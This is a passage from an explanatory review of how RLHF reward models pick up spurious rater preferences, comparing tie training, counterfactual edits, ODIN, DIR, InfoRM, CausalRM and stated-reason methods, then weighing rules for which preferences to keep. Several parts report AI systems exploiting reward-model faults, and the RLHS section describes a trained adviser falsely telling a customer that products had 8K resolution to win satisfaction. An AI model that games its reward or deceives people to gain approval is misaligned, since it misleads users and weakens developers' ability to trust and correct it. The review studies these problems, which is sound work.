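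Crome's theorem implies that the number of unnamed spurious attributes has little effect on the error, which grows only with the logarithm of that number. The proof assumes perfect edits, a simple form of reward, and that changing a core attribute never changes a spurious one. In practice it sometimes does, as when a clearer answer is also longer, which is partly why Crome includes ties. The theorem is therefore a reason to try the method, but the experiments are better evidence that it works.

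A developer could check the list by showing raters the original and upgraded answers without saying which is which. If raters consistently preferred the answers upgraded for accuracy but were split on those upgraded for "comprehensiveness", the developer would know that accuracy matters to the raters and that comprehensiveness is the language model's own standard.

### Ties with random labels

Moya and colleagues, whose theory explains how spurious features gain weight, propose a remedy that needs no change to the training procedure. They add to the data ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features, and randomly label one answer in each pair as the winner.

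Random labels on equally good answers can train a reward model to rely less on spurious features. Suppose two egg answers are equally good, a reward model scores the longer one a point higher, and a coin toss decides which is labelled better. The model's penalty is 0.31 if the toss favours the longer answer and 1.31 if it favours the shorter one, an average of 0.81. A model that scored both answers the same would have a penalty of 0.69 either way. An unfavourable toss raises the penalty by more than a favourable one lowers it, so each tie pulls the model toward equal scores on average. Because the two answers have the same core features, a linear model can close the gap only by changing its weights on spurious ones. The tosses must be fair, since always labelling the shorter answer as better would train the model to score longer answers lower.

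For a simplified linear case, Moya and colleagues prove that the share of the spurious weight that survives is at most

αλ / [αλ + (1 − α)σ²]

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the average squared difference in the spurious feature within ordinary pairs, and σ² is the same quantity within ties. If 75 percent of the pairs are ordinary and σ² is five times λ, the bound is 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 5), or 0.375. With 10 percent ties and the same ratio, it would be 0.64. If the ties differed no more than ordinary pairs do, 25 percent ties would guarantee a reduction only to 0.75. A modest share of ties can therefore lower the bound substantially, provided that they differ strongly in the spurious feature.

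In the earlier example with two features, where chosen answers had an average length advantage of 0.5, length had a weight of 0.27 and coverage had 0.47. If a quarter of the training pairs are ties with five times the usual contrast in length, the same equations give 0.08 for length and 0.56 for coverage. Coverage's weight rises because some of its effect is no longer attributed to length.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why length had weight. If raters liked length itself and the developer doesn't endorse that preference, the ties have the intended effect. If length was a proxy for a kind of coverage that the model measures poorly, the ties also remove useful information, and the model may become less accurate as long as length and that coverage remain associated.

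### The hotel experiment

Moya and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which learned to recommend one of two hotels. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities set each hotel's true value. Seven other details, including the street number, lobby size and number of employees, had no effect on the value but tracked it almost perfectly in training (correlation strength 0.99). They trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs. For tie training, they added pairs of hotels with nearly equal value, gave one hotel in each pair the best possible irrelevant details and the other the worst, and picked the preferred hotel at random. Ties made up 30 percent of the data.

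| Irrelevant details in the test | Ordinary training | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Track value, as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Unrelated to value | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Run opposite to value | 64.2% | 86.7% |

The gain under reversed correlation is large, and performance on the original task did not drop. More data alone doesn't explain the gain. The same number of ties, but with irrelevant details that still correlated with value, brought accuracy only to 76.9 percent when the correlation reversed. In a separate series of runs, a dataset with 10 percent ties gave about half the improvement of one with 50 percent.

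The model must still depend somewhat on the irrelevant details, because it scored between 83 and 92 percent across the three tests, and a model that ignored those details should do about equally well in all of them. The linear theory also doesn't explain the order of the scores. If the model still slightly favored big lobbies, it should do worst when big lobbies mark the worse hotel, but it did worst when lobby size was unrelated to which hotel was better.

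A bigger limitation is that the researchers knew which pairs were ties because they wrote the formula for a hotel's value, and nobody has such a formula for answers about eggs. Moya and colleagues suggest editing an attribute that the developer already distrusts, editing several plausible attributes such as style and length, or pairing answers across prompts as RRM does. They say that exact ties aren't necessary as long as the answers differ much more in spurious features than in quality, and the near-ties in their hotel experiment support this.

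Raters could supply ties too, but only between answers they like equally. Someone who likes long answers won't call a long and a short answer equal just because they have the same content. Raters' ties can therefore remove weight on features they don't care about, such as a stand-in the model picked up by itself. To remove a preference the raters do have, the developer must declare the tie against their judgment. Raters' ties may also be unstable, since the students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study often declared a tie in one rating format but not in the other.

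### Which ties help most

Training on every available tie takes computing power, and many ties have no effect on the model. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) work out how much each tie contributes. If a model already scores two tied answers equally, the tie has no effect. Otherwise, the strength of its push on the model is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the scores. A gap of 2 pushes about 15 times as hard as a gap of 0.1, and the push soon levels off at larger gaps. A tie's usefulness also depends on the direction of its push, which can be harmful and takes a lot of computation to calculate.

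The researchers prove that, if the differences between tied answers follow a suitable bell curve, a developer who knows only the gaps should pick the ties with the largest gaps. The developer can find these gaps using only scores from a model already trained on ordinary pairs.

They tried the rule on a version of the hotel task and on a safety task, in which the safe answer always wins and usually contains more emojis during training. Ties for the safety task pair a safe answer with a copy that has no emojis. With 500 ties and the correlations reversed, choosing the ties with the largest gaps gave 92.1 percent accuracy on the hotel task, compared with 74.6 percent for ties picked at random. On the safety task, accuracy was 68.4 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for random ties. For hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The more elaborate calculation, which also estimates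 direction, was no better on the hotel task and worse on the safety task, so the simpler rule seems good enough for tasks like these.

Selecting the ties with the largest score gaps could be risky when the ties are less reliable. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 ties by removing the friendly closing line from answers about boiling eggs, and in 50 of them the editor accidentally deletes the boiling time as well. A good reward model will rightly give the two answers in each of those 50 pairs very different scores. Picking the 100 largest gaps could then select most of the broken pairs, which would make up nearly half of the chosen set and teach the model that boiling times don't matter. A random selection of 100 would include about five. Moya, Matlia and colleagues assume that the pool of ties is sound and say that applying the method to natural data will require edits that preserve quality.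 A developer could have people check the selected pairs, which would at least take less work than checking the whole pool.

### Edits as probes during training

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edited answers to weight training pairs, without labelling the edited answers. Simple rules strip surface features such as formatting and padding from the chosen answer in each pair. The method then measures how much this changes the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, and gives the original pair less weight if the change is large. If removing the bold type from an answer about eggs cuts its lead from 1.2 points to 0.7, the pair counts half as much in that training step. An edit that reverses the ranking lowers the weight further, but never below a tenth.

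A bad edit does less harm here than it would as a training example, since it can only lower the weight of a genuine label. But the method can still discard legitimate preferences. For example, if numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, removing them should change the score, and DynaCF will treat the pair as suspect.

The researchers tested it on RM-Bench, whose hardest pairs match a plain correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. Accuracy on those pairs rose from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a reward model with 4 billion parameters and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for one with 8 billion. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the smaller model was no longer misled by style but had not learned to find the right answer.

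The timing of the measurement mattered. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, accuracy on the hardest pairs fell to 38.5 percent, below that of ordinary training. They explain that a reward model hasn't yet learned its shortcuts at that stage, so the edits single out the wrong pairs. Recalculating the weights more often gave steadily better results.

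## Can the components be kept apart inside the model, or by asking raters for reasons?

Shuffling prompts and editing answers both change the training data. A developer can instead redesign the reward model so that one part captures the unwanted feature and another produces the score. Another option is to ask raters why they made each choice.

### Taking out length

Early methods of this kind dealt with a single known feature, usually length. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. The sum of the two is trained to predict the raters' choices, and an extra penalty pushes the length output to correlate with the number of tokens and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the language model on the quality output. At the same answer length, language models trained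 this way did better than those trained on an ordinary reward model, with or without a direct penalty for long answers.

Removing the effect of length can also remove some of the quality signal. Suppose raters care only about coverage, which correlates with length at 0.5. With both measured in standard deviations, a length output of 0.5 × length and a quality output of coverage − 0.5 × length add up to coverage and meet all the training goals exactly. But the developer keeps only the quality output, which scores an answer 0.5 lower if it is one standard deviation longer and equally complete. This output correlates with true coverage at 0.87, and the correlation would fall to 0.6 if coverage and length correlated at 0.8. Partialling out an overall rating does the same kind of damage when that rating carries real information.

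The length-controlled win rate has the same weakness. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of language model affects the judge's verdict, and estimate what the verdict would be without that effect. Suppose a new model matches the baseline in length and content on half of the instructions and wins 50 percent of the time there. On the other half, it adds a useful step that makes its answers longer, and wins 73 percent of the time.

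| | Share of instructions | Win rate | Win rate with the length term set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length, same content | Half | 50% | 50% |
| Longer, with a useful extra step | Half | 73% | 50% |
| All instructions | | 62% | 50% |

The regression has no term for useful steps, so it attributes the whole advantage to length and removes that advantage. If the judge just liked long answers, the numbers would be the same and the correction would be right. Adding a measure of coverage to the regression would help if some answers were longer without being more complete.

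Dubois and colleagues guard against a deliberate version of this problem. A developer could shorten a model's answers wherever it does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to length and the correction discounts them. A weak penalty on the length term makes the regression attribute results to the model's own ability first. They found that the penalty doesn't affect models whose answers haven't been manipulated, so it wouldn't preserve the useful step in the example.

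### Comparing length within a pair

ODIN measures the correlation between score and length across a batch of answers to different prompts, so it can miss a preference for longer answers within each prompt. Suppose the answers to an egg question have 100 and 200 words and score 1 and 2, while the answers to a tax question have 300 and 400 words and score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation across the four answers is zero, but the longer answer scores one point higher under both prompts. Adding the same amount to both scores for a prompt doesn't affect Bradley-Terry training, so a reward model can lower all its scores on prompts that draw long answers and keep its preference for length.

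*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by comparing the two answers in each pair. Its method, DIR, adds a small classifier trained to predict which answer is longer from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of them. The reward model learns to predict the raters' choices while making the classifier's task as hard as possible. The method therefore keeps information that predicts those choices and discards information about a named feature, such as length. However, the length classifier learns only which answer is longer, so it could miss a preference for medium length.

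DIR reduced the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.468. The remaining correlation is hard to interpret because it may come partly from differences between prompts. In the training data, chosen answers were on average about 84 tokens shorter than rejected ones, so a tendency for chosen answers to be longer can't explain the ordinary model's correlation.

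The results were clearer for formatting. Li, Cheng and colleagues added a small number of pairs, about 2 percent of the data, that falsely marked a bold or list version of an answer as better. An ordinary reward model then chose bold versions 89.0 percent of the time and list versions 92.5 percent of the time. DIR lowered these rates to 51.2 and 52.0 percent. Accuracy fell from 98.3 to 93.0 percent in one of the four RewardBench categories but rose by 6.5 to 8.7 points in the other three. Deleting the false pairs also removed the bias but lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points in all four categories. That loss is surprisingly large for removing 2 percent of the data, so differences between training runs may explain part of these changes.

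In principle, DIR removes more than it needs to. A reward model could prefer long answers for half of the prompts and short ones for the rest because users had asked for those lengths. That would be ideal, and its choices overall would carry no information about which answer was longer. But DIR removes this information from the internal representation, before the score, and without it the model can't enforce a one-sentence limit. In practice the removal is incomplete. A language model trained with DIR scored 78.0 percent on IFEval, a test that includes instructions about length, compared with 72.8 percent for the baseline, so any harm to instructions about length must have been small.

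### Compressing the representation

All of these methods need a developer to name the unwanted feature. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this with InfoRM, which uses an information bottleneck to compress each answer into a short list of numbers and adds random noise to them before calculating the score. Training penalizes the reward model for preserving precise detail through the noise, which encourages the model to keep only details that help predict the label.

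InfoRM improved RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 3.8 points for all four base models that Miao and colleagues tried, while accuracy on data like the training set barely changed. Language models trained on its scores also won more comparisons judged by GPT-4. But on prompts about harmful requests, their win rate still declined late in training, a sign that they had begun to exploit faults in the reward model. Miao and colleagues reduced this with a second penalty on answers whose compressed representations lie far from those of the starting model's answers.

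InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict the label. Miao and colleagues call such information irrelevant to preference, but length does help predict the label if chosen answers tend to be longer. The bottleneck may even favour length over coverage, because a single number can record an answer's length, while recording which of the user's needs it covers takes much more detail. Li, Cheng and colleagues similarly object that compression alone can't guarantee the removal of a bias when nothing in the training objective refers to it.

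### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, extend InfoRM by giving the discarded information a place of its own. Their reward model, CausalRM, converts its internal representation of a prompt and answer into two lists of numbers. They call the 128 numbers in one list causal and the 512 in the other non-causal. Training has four parts:

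1. A reward head calculates the score from the causal list alone and learns to predict the raters' choices.
2. A penalty limits how much detail either list can hold, as in InfoRM.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild the original representation from both lists together, so that neither can simply go blank.
4. An adversarial head tries to predict the raters' choices from the non-causal list.

The fourth part uses gradient reversal. Normally, the correction that improves a prediction passes back through the whole network. Here, the correction's sign flips when it leaves the adversarial head, so the head gets better at predicting choices from the non-causal list while the rest of the network changes the list to make that harder.

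To test sensitivity to length, Yang and colleagues grouped correct solutions to mathematics problems by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. To test what they call sycophancy, they added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80 percent of chosen answers and 20 percent of rejected ones in the training data. In the test data, they gave each answer a 30 percent chance of the same opening. The methods they compared included ODIN and MMD, which makes the distribution of scores similar across values of a named feature.

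| Reward model | Needs the feature named? | Variation in score across lengths | Accuracy with the opening added |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | No | 0.14 | 66.8% |
| ODIN | Yes | 0.12 | 66.7% |
| MMD | Yes | 0.09 | 67.1% |
| CausalRM | No | 0.03 | 70.6% |

An ordinary reward model scored 59.2 percent with the opening added, down from 70.6 percent when both training and test data were clean. The opening appears on only one of the two answers in 42 percent of test pairs. A model that always chose the answer with the opening in those pairs, and was otherwise as accurate as before, would score about 62 percent. The ordinary model therefore did about as badly as if it had judged those pairs by the opening alone. The opening had little effect on CausalRM, which lost only 1.7 points.

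The opening is a stock phrase, though, and doesn't agree with anything the user believes, so the test provides little evidence about flattery. The length test also averages over solutions to different problems, so, as in the example with eggs and tax, a flat average doesn't rule out a preference for the longer of two solutions to the same problem.

### What would make one part causal?

CausalRM learns from the same labels as any other reward model, so the proof that some sets of labels fit both raters who like length and raters who don't also applies to it. Its training goal also seems to work against its purpose. The adversarial head pushes anything that predicts raters' choices out of the non-causal list. That should include any dangerous spurious feature, because a spurious feature is dangerous only if it predicts those choices. If the decoder still needs the feature to rebuild the original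 representation, the feature can only go in the causal list, which determines the score.

In the test with the planted opening, when only one answer in a training pair had the opening, it was the chosen answer 94 percent of the time. Given the training goal, such a useful clue should end up in the causal list. CausalRM still resisted it, which the method's own explanation doesn't account for. Removing the adversarial head lowered accuracy on this test by 3.3 points, and removing both limits on detail lowered it by 24.6 points. Perhaps the combination of noise and penalties discourages reliance on any single clue, but the experiments don't test this.

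Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is identifiable, meaning a method could recover it up to a reversible relabelling. The proof assumes data from several environments, such as forums with different writing habits. Spurious features may behave differently across environments, but the causal features must determine the reward in the same way, and the learned causal part must look the same in all of them. These assumptions would justify the word "causal", because a feature that raters don't respond to could be identified when its relationship with the labels changed between environments. But CausalRM's training procedure uses a single set of preference pairs and no information about environments, so it doesn't enforce the proof's conditions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that recovering true causes from ordinary preference data remains an open problem in general.

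The better evidence for CausalRM comes from editing answers. The researchers changed only the final answer of a math solution and checked whether the score moved in the right direction. When a correct answer was made wrong, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1 percent of cases, compared with 65.0 percent for an ordinary reward model. When a wrong answer was made correct, the score rose in 86.6 percent of cases, compared with 63.7 percent. This shows that CausalRM's score depends on the final answer more reliably than the ordinary model's does. The test works because mathematics has an independent standard of correctness, which "a better tone" lacks.

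Chen and colleagues, who built ODIN, were more cautious about what an algorithm can separate on its own. They cited a result showing that generative models cannot separate factors without supervision unless one makes assumptions about both the model and the data. They therefore supervised every output except one. In ODIN, a person decides that length is unwanted, and "quality" means whatever else predicts the labels.

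### Using a stated reason

Raters could supply some of the missing information by saying why they preferred an answer. The clearest test of this comes from robotics. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to judge a simulated robot arm that should handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it, so a model could predict every preference from colour. They then tested the models with the colours swapped.

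Their method, ReCouPLe, attaches a reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A fixed language model turns the reason into a direction in the space that the reward model uses to represent the robot's movements. If φ represents a movement and ψ the reason, the part of φ that lies along the reason is

(φ · ψ / |ψ|²) ψ

and the rest is at right angles to it. The score splits in the same way. Training requires the part along the reason to predict the preference, and in the stricter version of the method it pushes the remaining parts of the two movements' scores to be equal. Suppose the preferred movement leads by 1 in a direction that stands for size and by 1 in a direction at right angles that stands for colour. A label alone allows the model to credit either one. The stated reason credits size and pushes the contribution of colour toward zero.

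For the stricter version, the table gives accuracy with the colours swapped. The middle column shows results for a simpler method that also receives the reasons but doesn't split the score.

| Test | No reasons | Reasons, no split | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, trained on two tasks | 60.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Place, trained on two tasks | 82.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| Pick up from camera images, two tasks | 16.7% | 29.0% | 70.7% |
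| Pick up from camera images, four tasks | 53.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |

Accuracy didn't improve on every task, and for pulling a cube in the version without images, it fell from 90.7 to 86.0 percent. Reasons for only a quarter of the pairs were enough to reach 78.3 percent on the first test in the table. In another set of robot tasks, accuracy on a task not seen in training rose from 54.7 to 66.3 percent.

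The reason may help by connecting the tasks. The reward model learns its own representation of movements, so with a single task it could meet the training goal by placing colour along the direction labelled "larger". This is harder when the same reason accompanies red cubes in one task and blue cubes in another. The model without reasons was also trained on both tasks, and the task descriptions even mentioned the larger cube, but nothing indicated that the same feature explained the preferences in both. In this respect, a shared reason plays a role similar to that of the environments in Yang and colleagues' proof.

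### When the reason is wrong

A program, not a person, gave the reasons in these experiments. In the cube tasks, it attached the true reason to every pair. In the other robot tasks, it picked reasons at random but favoured the reward components that had contributed most to the preference. Hwang and colleagues say that reasons from people may be noisy or costly to collect.

People's reasons can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Nisbett and Wilson's students said they disliked a lecturer because of his accent, when his manner had probably affected how they judged the accent. Participants in Wu's experiment explained choices they hadn't made. Suppose a tidy layout decides 30 out of 100 choices between equally complete answers, and all 30 raters write that the winner was "more complete". ReCouPLe would have to fit those choices along the direction for completeness. Since it learns its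 own representation, it could do so by representing tidy answers as more complete. The reward model would then have a halo effect too, and anyone inspecting it would see a high score for completeness.

Reasons can still be useful despite such errors. In the example from *Beyond Preferences*, the rater's praise for a considerate tone suggested an explanation that a regression would have missed and that a developer could test with an edited pair. Similarly, if raters say they chose a longer answer for its coverage, an editor can remove the extra coverage without changing the answer's length and show the new pair to similar raters. If the stated reason is right, the preference should weaken or disappear. If raters still choose the longer answer just as often, the reason didn't explain the choice. ReCouPLe's results with a quarter of the reasons suggest that a developer might need to collect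 only a modest number, which would leave more money for checking them.

Reasons for preferring one text to another are also harder to use than "the cube is larger". A rater who writes "clearer" may mean shorter sentences, a better order or fewer technical terms. ReCouPLe handled 16 paraphrases of its reason without losing accuracy, but all 16 referred to the same fact about the cubes. A word that stands for different features in different answers would give the model a single direction for all of them.

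### Do named scores measure what their names say?

Some developers ask raters for separate scores instead of reasons, then train a reward model with one head, or output, for each score. ArmoRM, an openly available reward model, has 19 heads with names such as helpfulness, safety and verbosity. A small network uses the prompt to set how much each head contributes to the final score. A head's name identifies only the ratings it learned to predict, so having separate heads does not guarantee that the components are separate. Any halo in those ratings will pass into the head.

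A good final score doesn't show that the heads' names are accurate. The network that sets the weights can compensate for a poor head by relying on others, and heads with overlapping content can substitute for one another. Suppose true helpfulness and true correctness correlate at 0.9 and follow bell curves. A head that perfectly measured only correctness would still pick the more helpful of two answers about 86 percent of the time, so it would look like an excellent helpfulness head.

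Ordinary preference labels can also make an accurate head look inaccurate. If raters choose the less wordy answer 60 percent of the time, a perfect verbosity head will score the chosen answer higher only 40 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The same could happen to an accurate helpfulness head on pairs where raters were choosing the less harmful answer.

Pairs of answers that differ in one quality make a fairer test. A developer could search a dataset like HelpSteer2 for pairs whose ratings differ widely in verbosity but little in anything else, although those ratings may contain halo too. Editing answers avoids that problem, as when Yang and colleagues changed only the final answer to a mathematics problem. For the egg question, a developer could change the boiling time, the layout and the friendly closing line one at a time and record how each head's score changes. A wrong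 boiling time should sharply lower correctness and leave friendliness alone. It should also lower helpfulness, because wrong advice is less helpful, so a change in two scores isn't always a fault. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand which scores each edit should change.

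## Which components should alignment keep?

A developer who knew exactly why raters chose each answer would still have to decide which of those reasons a model should learn from. Suppose tests proved that bold type decided 30 percent of the choices between answers about eggs. The developer could let the model learn that preference and apply it to every future user, or remove it, but couldn't determine from the test results alone which to do.

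People who argue about this tend to rely on one of four rules:

- **Prompt rule:** reward only the prompt-related component.
- **Influence rule:** reward whatever truly moved the rater, and nothing that merely accompanied it.
- **Stability rule:** reward what stays the same across raters, occasions and settings.
- **Endorsement rule:** reward what people would approve of on reflection, or what leads to a good result later.

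The table shows whether a developer who applied each rule strictly would keep seven common influences on raters' choices.

| Influence | Prompt rule | Influence rule | Stability rule | Endorsement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Where the request calls for it | If raters like length itself | Only in part, since tastes differ | Where the user wants it |
| Clear grammar | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
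| Politeness | Mostly no | Yes | Probably | Usually |
| Confident tone | Mostly no | Yes | No, its effect varies between datasets | Where the facts justify it |
| Agreement with the user | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Where the user is right |
| Refusing a harmful request | Yes | Only if raters liked the refusal | Doubtful, since datasets conflict | Depends on who is asked |
| Honesty | Mostly no | Only where raters notice falsehoods | Only where raters notice falsehoods | Usually |

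### Rewarding only what depends on the prompt

One argument for the prompt rule is that a language model can earn a prompt-free bonus on every prompt. Suppose a friendly closing line adds 0.3 points to any answer. Knowing that eggs take longer to boil at high altitude adds 2 points, but only one question in 50 calls for it. The closing line is then worth 0.3 points per answer on average and the knowledge 0.04, so training favors the closing line more strongly. The line is also far easier to produce. The model will add it even where nobody wants it, such as in a legal notice. If most prompt-free preferences behave like this, a developer loses little by dropping them all.

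A model can earn a reward for clear grammar on every prompt, but the reward stops growing once the grammar is clear, and by then the user has benefited. The reward for length has no such limit. A preference seems easier to exploit if its reward keeps growing after the benefit stops, which can be true of some preferences that apply regardless of the prompt but not others.

Honesty is a worse problem for the rule. Compare "A hard yolk takes eleven minutes" with "A hard yolk takes three minutes". One is true and the other false whatever the user asked, so much of a preference for the true one is prompt-free, and a strict developer would discard it. Shorten the answers to "Eleven minutes" and "Three minutes", and the preference becomes prompt-related, because the right answer now depends on the question. Nobody would want the reward for accuracy to depend on whether a model writes in full sentences.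 (Honesty isn't entirely prompt-free, since a novelist may want a line for a character who can't cook.)

A developer following the rule would also keep some faults, such as flattery, because it depends on the opinion in the prompt. Refusals should do well under the rule, but a crude measure of fit can misjudge even these, as when CARP's decoder treated them as off-topic. RRM did worse on reasoning questions in one test, which is a further hint that training for fit can reduce accuracy.

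A milder version lets the reward model learn prompt-free preferences but limits their effect on the reward. If a developer caps the style bonus at 0.2 points, style can settle the choice between two equally good egg answers but can't make up for content that scores a point lower. When β is 0.1, even 0.2 points would multiply the odds of the favoured style by e², or about 7, so the cap protects content much better than variety. The developer also has to decide which prompt-free features count as style, and including honesty would be a mistake.

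### Rewarding whatever moved the rater

Supporters of the influence rule argue that people usually know what they like better than a developer does. If a feature influenced a person's choice, it is evidence of what that person likes, and a developer who removes its influence substitutes their own taste. On this view, developers should remove only features that co-occurred with the choice without affecting it. Counterfactual pairs are well suited to identifying those features. Judging by the edits that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested on people, a developer following this rule would keep structure and drop jargon.

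Respecting a person's choice matters most when the choice affects that person. Many raters judge answers to prompts that someone else wrote, and the trained model then serves users who had no say in the ratings. A rater who likes long answers has a good claim to receive them, but it is much less clear why everyone else should receive them too.

Raters can also be influenced by things they would not endorse. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most of the factual errors in authoritative texts. If the authoritative tone made them miss the errors, it did affect their judgments, but few of them would want a model to learn from that effect.

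A rater's false belief about the model can have a similar effect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who expects the trained car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car still swerves now and then, training it on that preference could send it off the cliff.

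They tested whether such beliefs affect real choices. Of 259 people recruited online, 146 passed the quality checks. Some had first watched a simulated car drive well, some had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the rest had seen neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each with a faster clip and a more cautious one. People who had seen the crash favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015). Across all pairings of one person from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash was more cautious 31 percentage points more often than they were less cautious. The effect is small, and neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only choices that participants made with extreme confidence.

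In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent moved at random and how often the simulated raters believed it did. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best results, but not always. When the agent moved at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for raters who expected no random moves. When the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, raters who expected no random moves did better, with 3.1 compared with 1.5 for raters who knew the true rate. The paper defines the ideal belief as the one that produces the best trained agent, so it need not be true.

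They also prove, for a simplified case, that a mistaken belief costs the trained agent at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where δ is the error in the rater's estimate of an action's value and γ is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.1 could cost as much as 10, so the guarantee is loose for agents that plan far ahead.

Raters of language models could easily make the same kind of mistake. A rater who thinks a model looked up its figures has good reason to prefer an answer that states them without hedging. If the model made the figures up, the confident tone still influenced the rater, so a developer who followed the influence rule would keep the preference. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits and showing them its latest behaviour as training proceeds. Supporters of the influence rule should be able to accept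 this, because it corrects raters' factual beliefs without changing their tastes. But someone still has to choose which facts raters need, and that brings the rule closer to one based on what people would endorse.

### Rewarding what stays the same

The stability rule uses repetition as evidence that a preference reflects something real about an answer. Such a preference should recur when the same person sees the answer a week later, when someone else judges it, and when the question's wording changes. Preferences caused by a passing mood or the answer's position on the screen should not recur in this way.

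Ghafouri and colleagues apply this mainly to individual raters and don't require perfect consistency. They consider it defensible to train on a weak preference, such as that of a rater who picks the same answer in 75 percent of contexts. Yang and colleagues apply the same idea to environments instead of raters in their proof about causal features.

Biases can be as stable as good judgment. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every check for consistency, even if the developer meant something else. Comparing raters would expose that misreading if others read the word differently, but it wouldn't expose a bias they all share, such as overlooking errors in confident prose.

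Legitimate tastes can also vary. A developer who kept only shared preferences would discard the preference for paragraphs over bullet points held by a minority in Community Alignment. Refusals are a more serious case. Chatbot Arena voters and HH-RLHF raters had opposite preferences about them, so a developer who kept only influences with the same direction in both datasets could discard the preference for refusing harmful requests along with the taste for flippant jokes.

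A defender of the rule could look for stable reasons instead of stable features. Raters who disagree about length may still agree that one sentence is best for a user who asked for one sentence. The rule would then keep many legitimate tastes that it would otherwise discard. But a developer can make almost any preference look stable by adding enough conditions, such as limiting it to one forum, one topic and one kind of user, so the conditions need their own justification.

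The cause of a disagreement matters too, and it may not be clear from the spread of scores. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend rewriting the instructions if raters understand "helpful" differently, and consider adapting the model to different people if raters differ in their values.

### Rewarding what people would endorse later

The endorsement rule is based on the idea that people would change some of their choices if they knew what had influenced them or what would follow, and that the changed choices deserve more weight than the originals. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that feedback collected right after an interaction may overweight surface qualities and underweight later results.

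Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *RLHS* how much this can matter. They trained a language model to advise simulated customers choosing among three products. The adviser could see each product's features, but the customers had to ask. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked the feature they needed scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have done scored 0.8. A second language model played the customers and judged the advice.

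When the judge gave its verdict right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the customers' real scores fell below zero. In one case, the trained adviser told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. When the judge first saw a simulated purchase and its result, satisfaction and real scores rose together. The simulator can work without seeing the adviser's claims, so the adviser gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is. Liang and colleagues also report gains in a study with human participants.

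This is strong evidence against relying on immediate approval in tasks like shopping, where a program can check whether the customer got the right product. It is harder to say what result would show that a poem is good. Good results and reflective approval can also conflict. Rude instructions for cooking an egg work as well as polite ones, yet most people would want the polite ones. A false reassurance might calm a student who then passes an exam, but the student could reasonably object after learning the truth.

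The verdict may also depend on the end date chosen, since *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of a chosen period. A writer may resent blunt criticism at first and be grateful for it after the book comes out. The model can also influence the later preferences, so someone flattered for a year might sincerely approve of the assistant that flattered them.

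A developer could avoid the expense of waiting for results by asking people what they value. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the stated priorities of 1,396 PRISM participants with their ratings of 29,347 answers. On average, participants scored the importance of helpfulness and factual accuracy at about 90 out of 100. But length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey hadn't covered, were at least as closely associated with ratings as text measures designed to match the stated priorities.

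The text measures may have missed what people meant by their own standards, so the results don't establish that people ignored them. Participants who gave a quality high priority did favour answers from models that other participants saw as strong on it. Either way, a developer can't turn a general wish for "factual" answers into a reliable weight on any feature of the text. Correcting raters' choices on such weak evidence could make the labels worse, just as removing the halo effect can make ratings less accurate.

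### Can ties help when raters see only what looks good?

Tie training appears to be a cheaper way to apply a better standard, but critics have questioned whether it works when raters can judge only how convincing an answer is. Such raters will call two equally convincing answers equal even if one is wrong, and training on that tie will teach the model to ignore the error.

Defenders of the method reply that raters can examine some pairs more carefully than others. Suppose a quick verdict correlates at 0.8 with an answer's real quality and a slow one at 0.95. Slow verdicts cost too much to collect for the whole dataset, but a developer could use them to find pairs that are tied in quality but that a quick rater would not call equal. Labeling these pairs at random would reduce the weight on features that impress only quick raters. The defenders accept that ties can't correct for anything careful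 raters miss.

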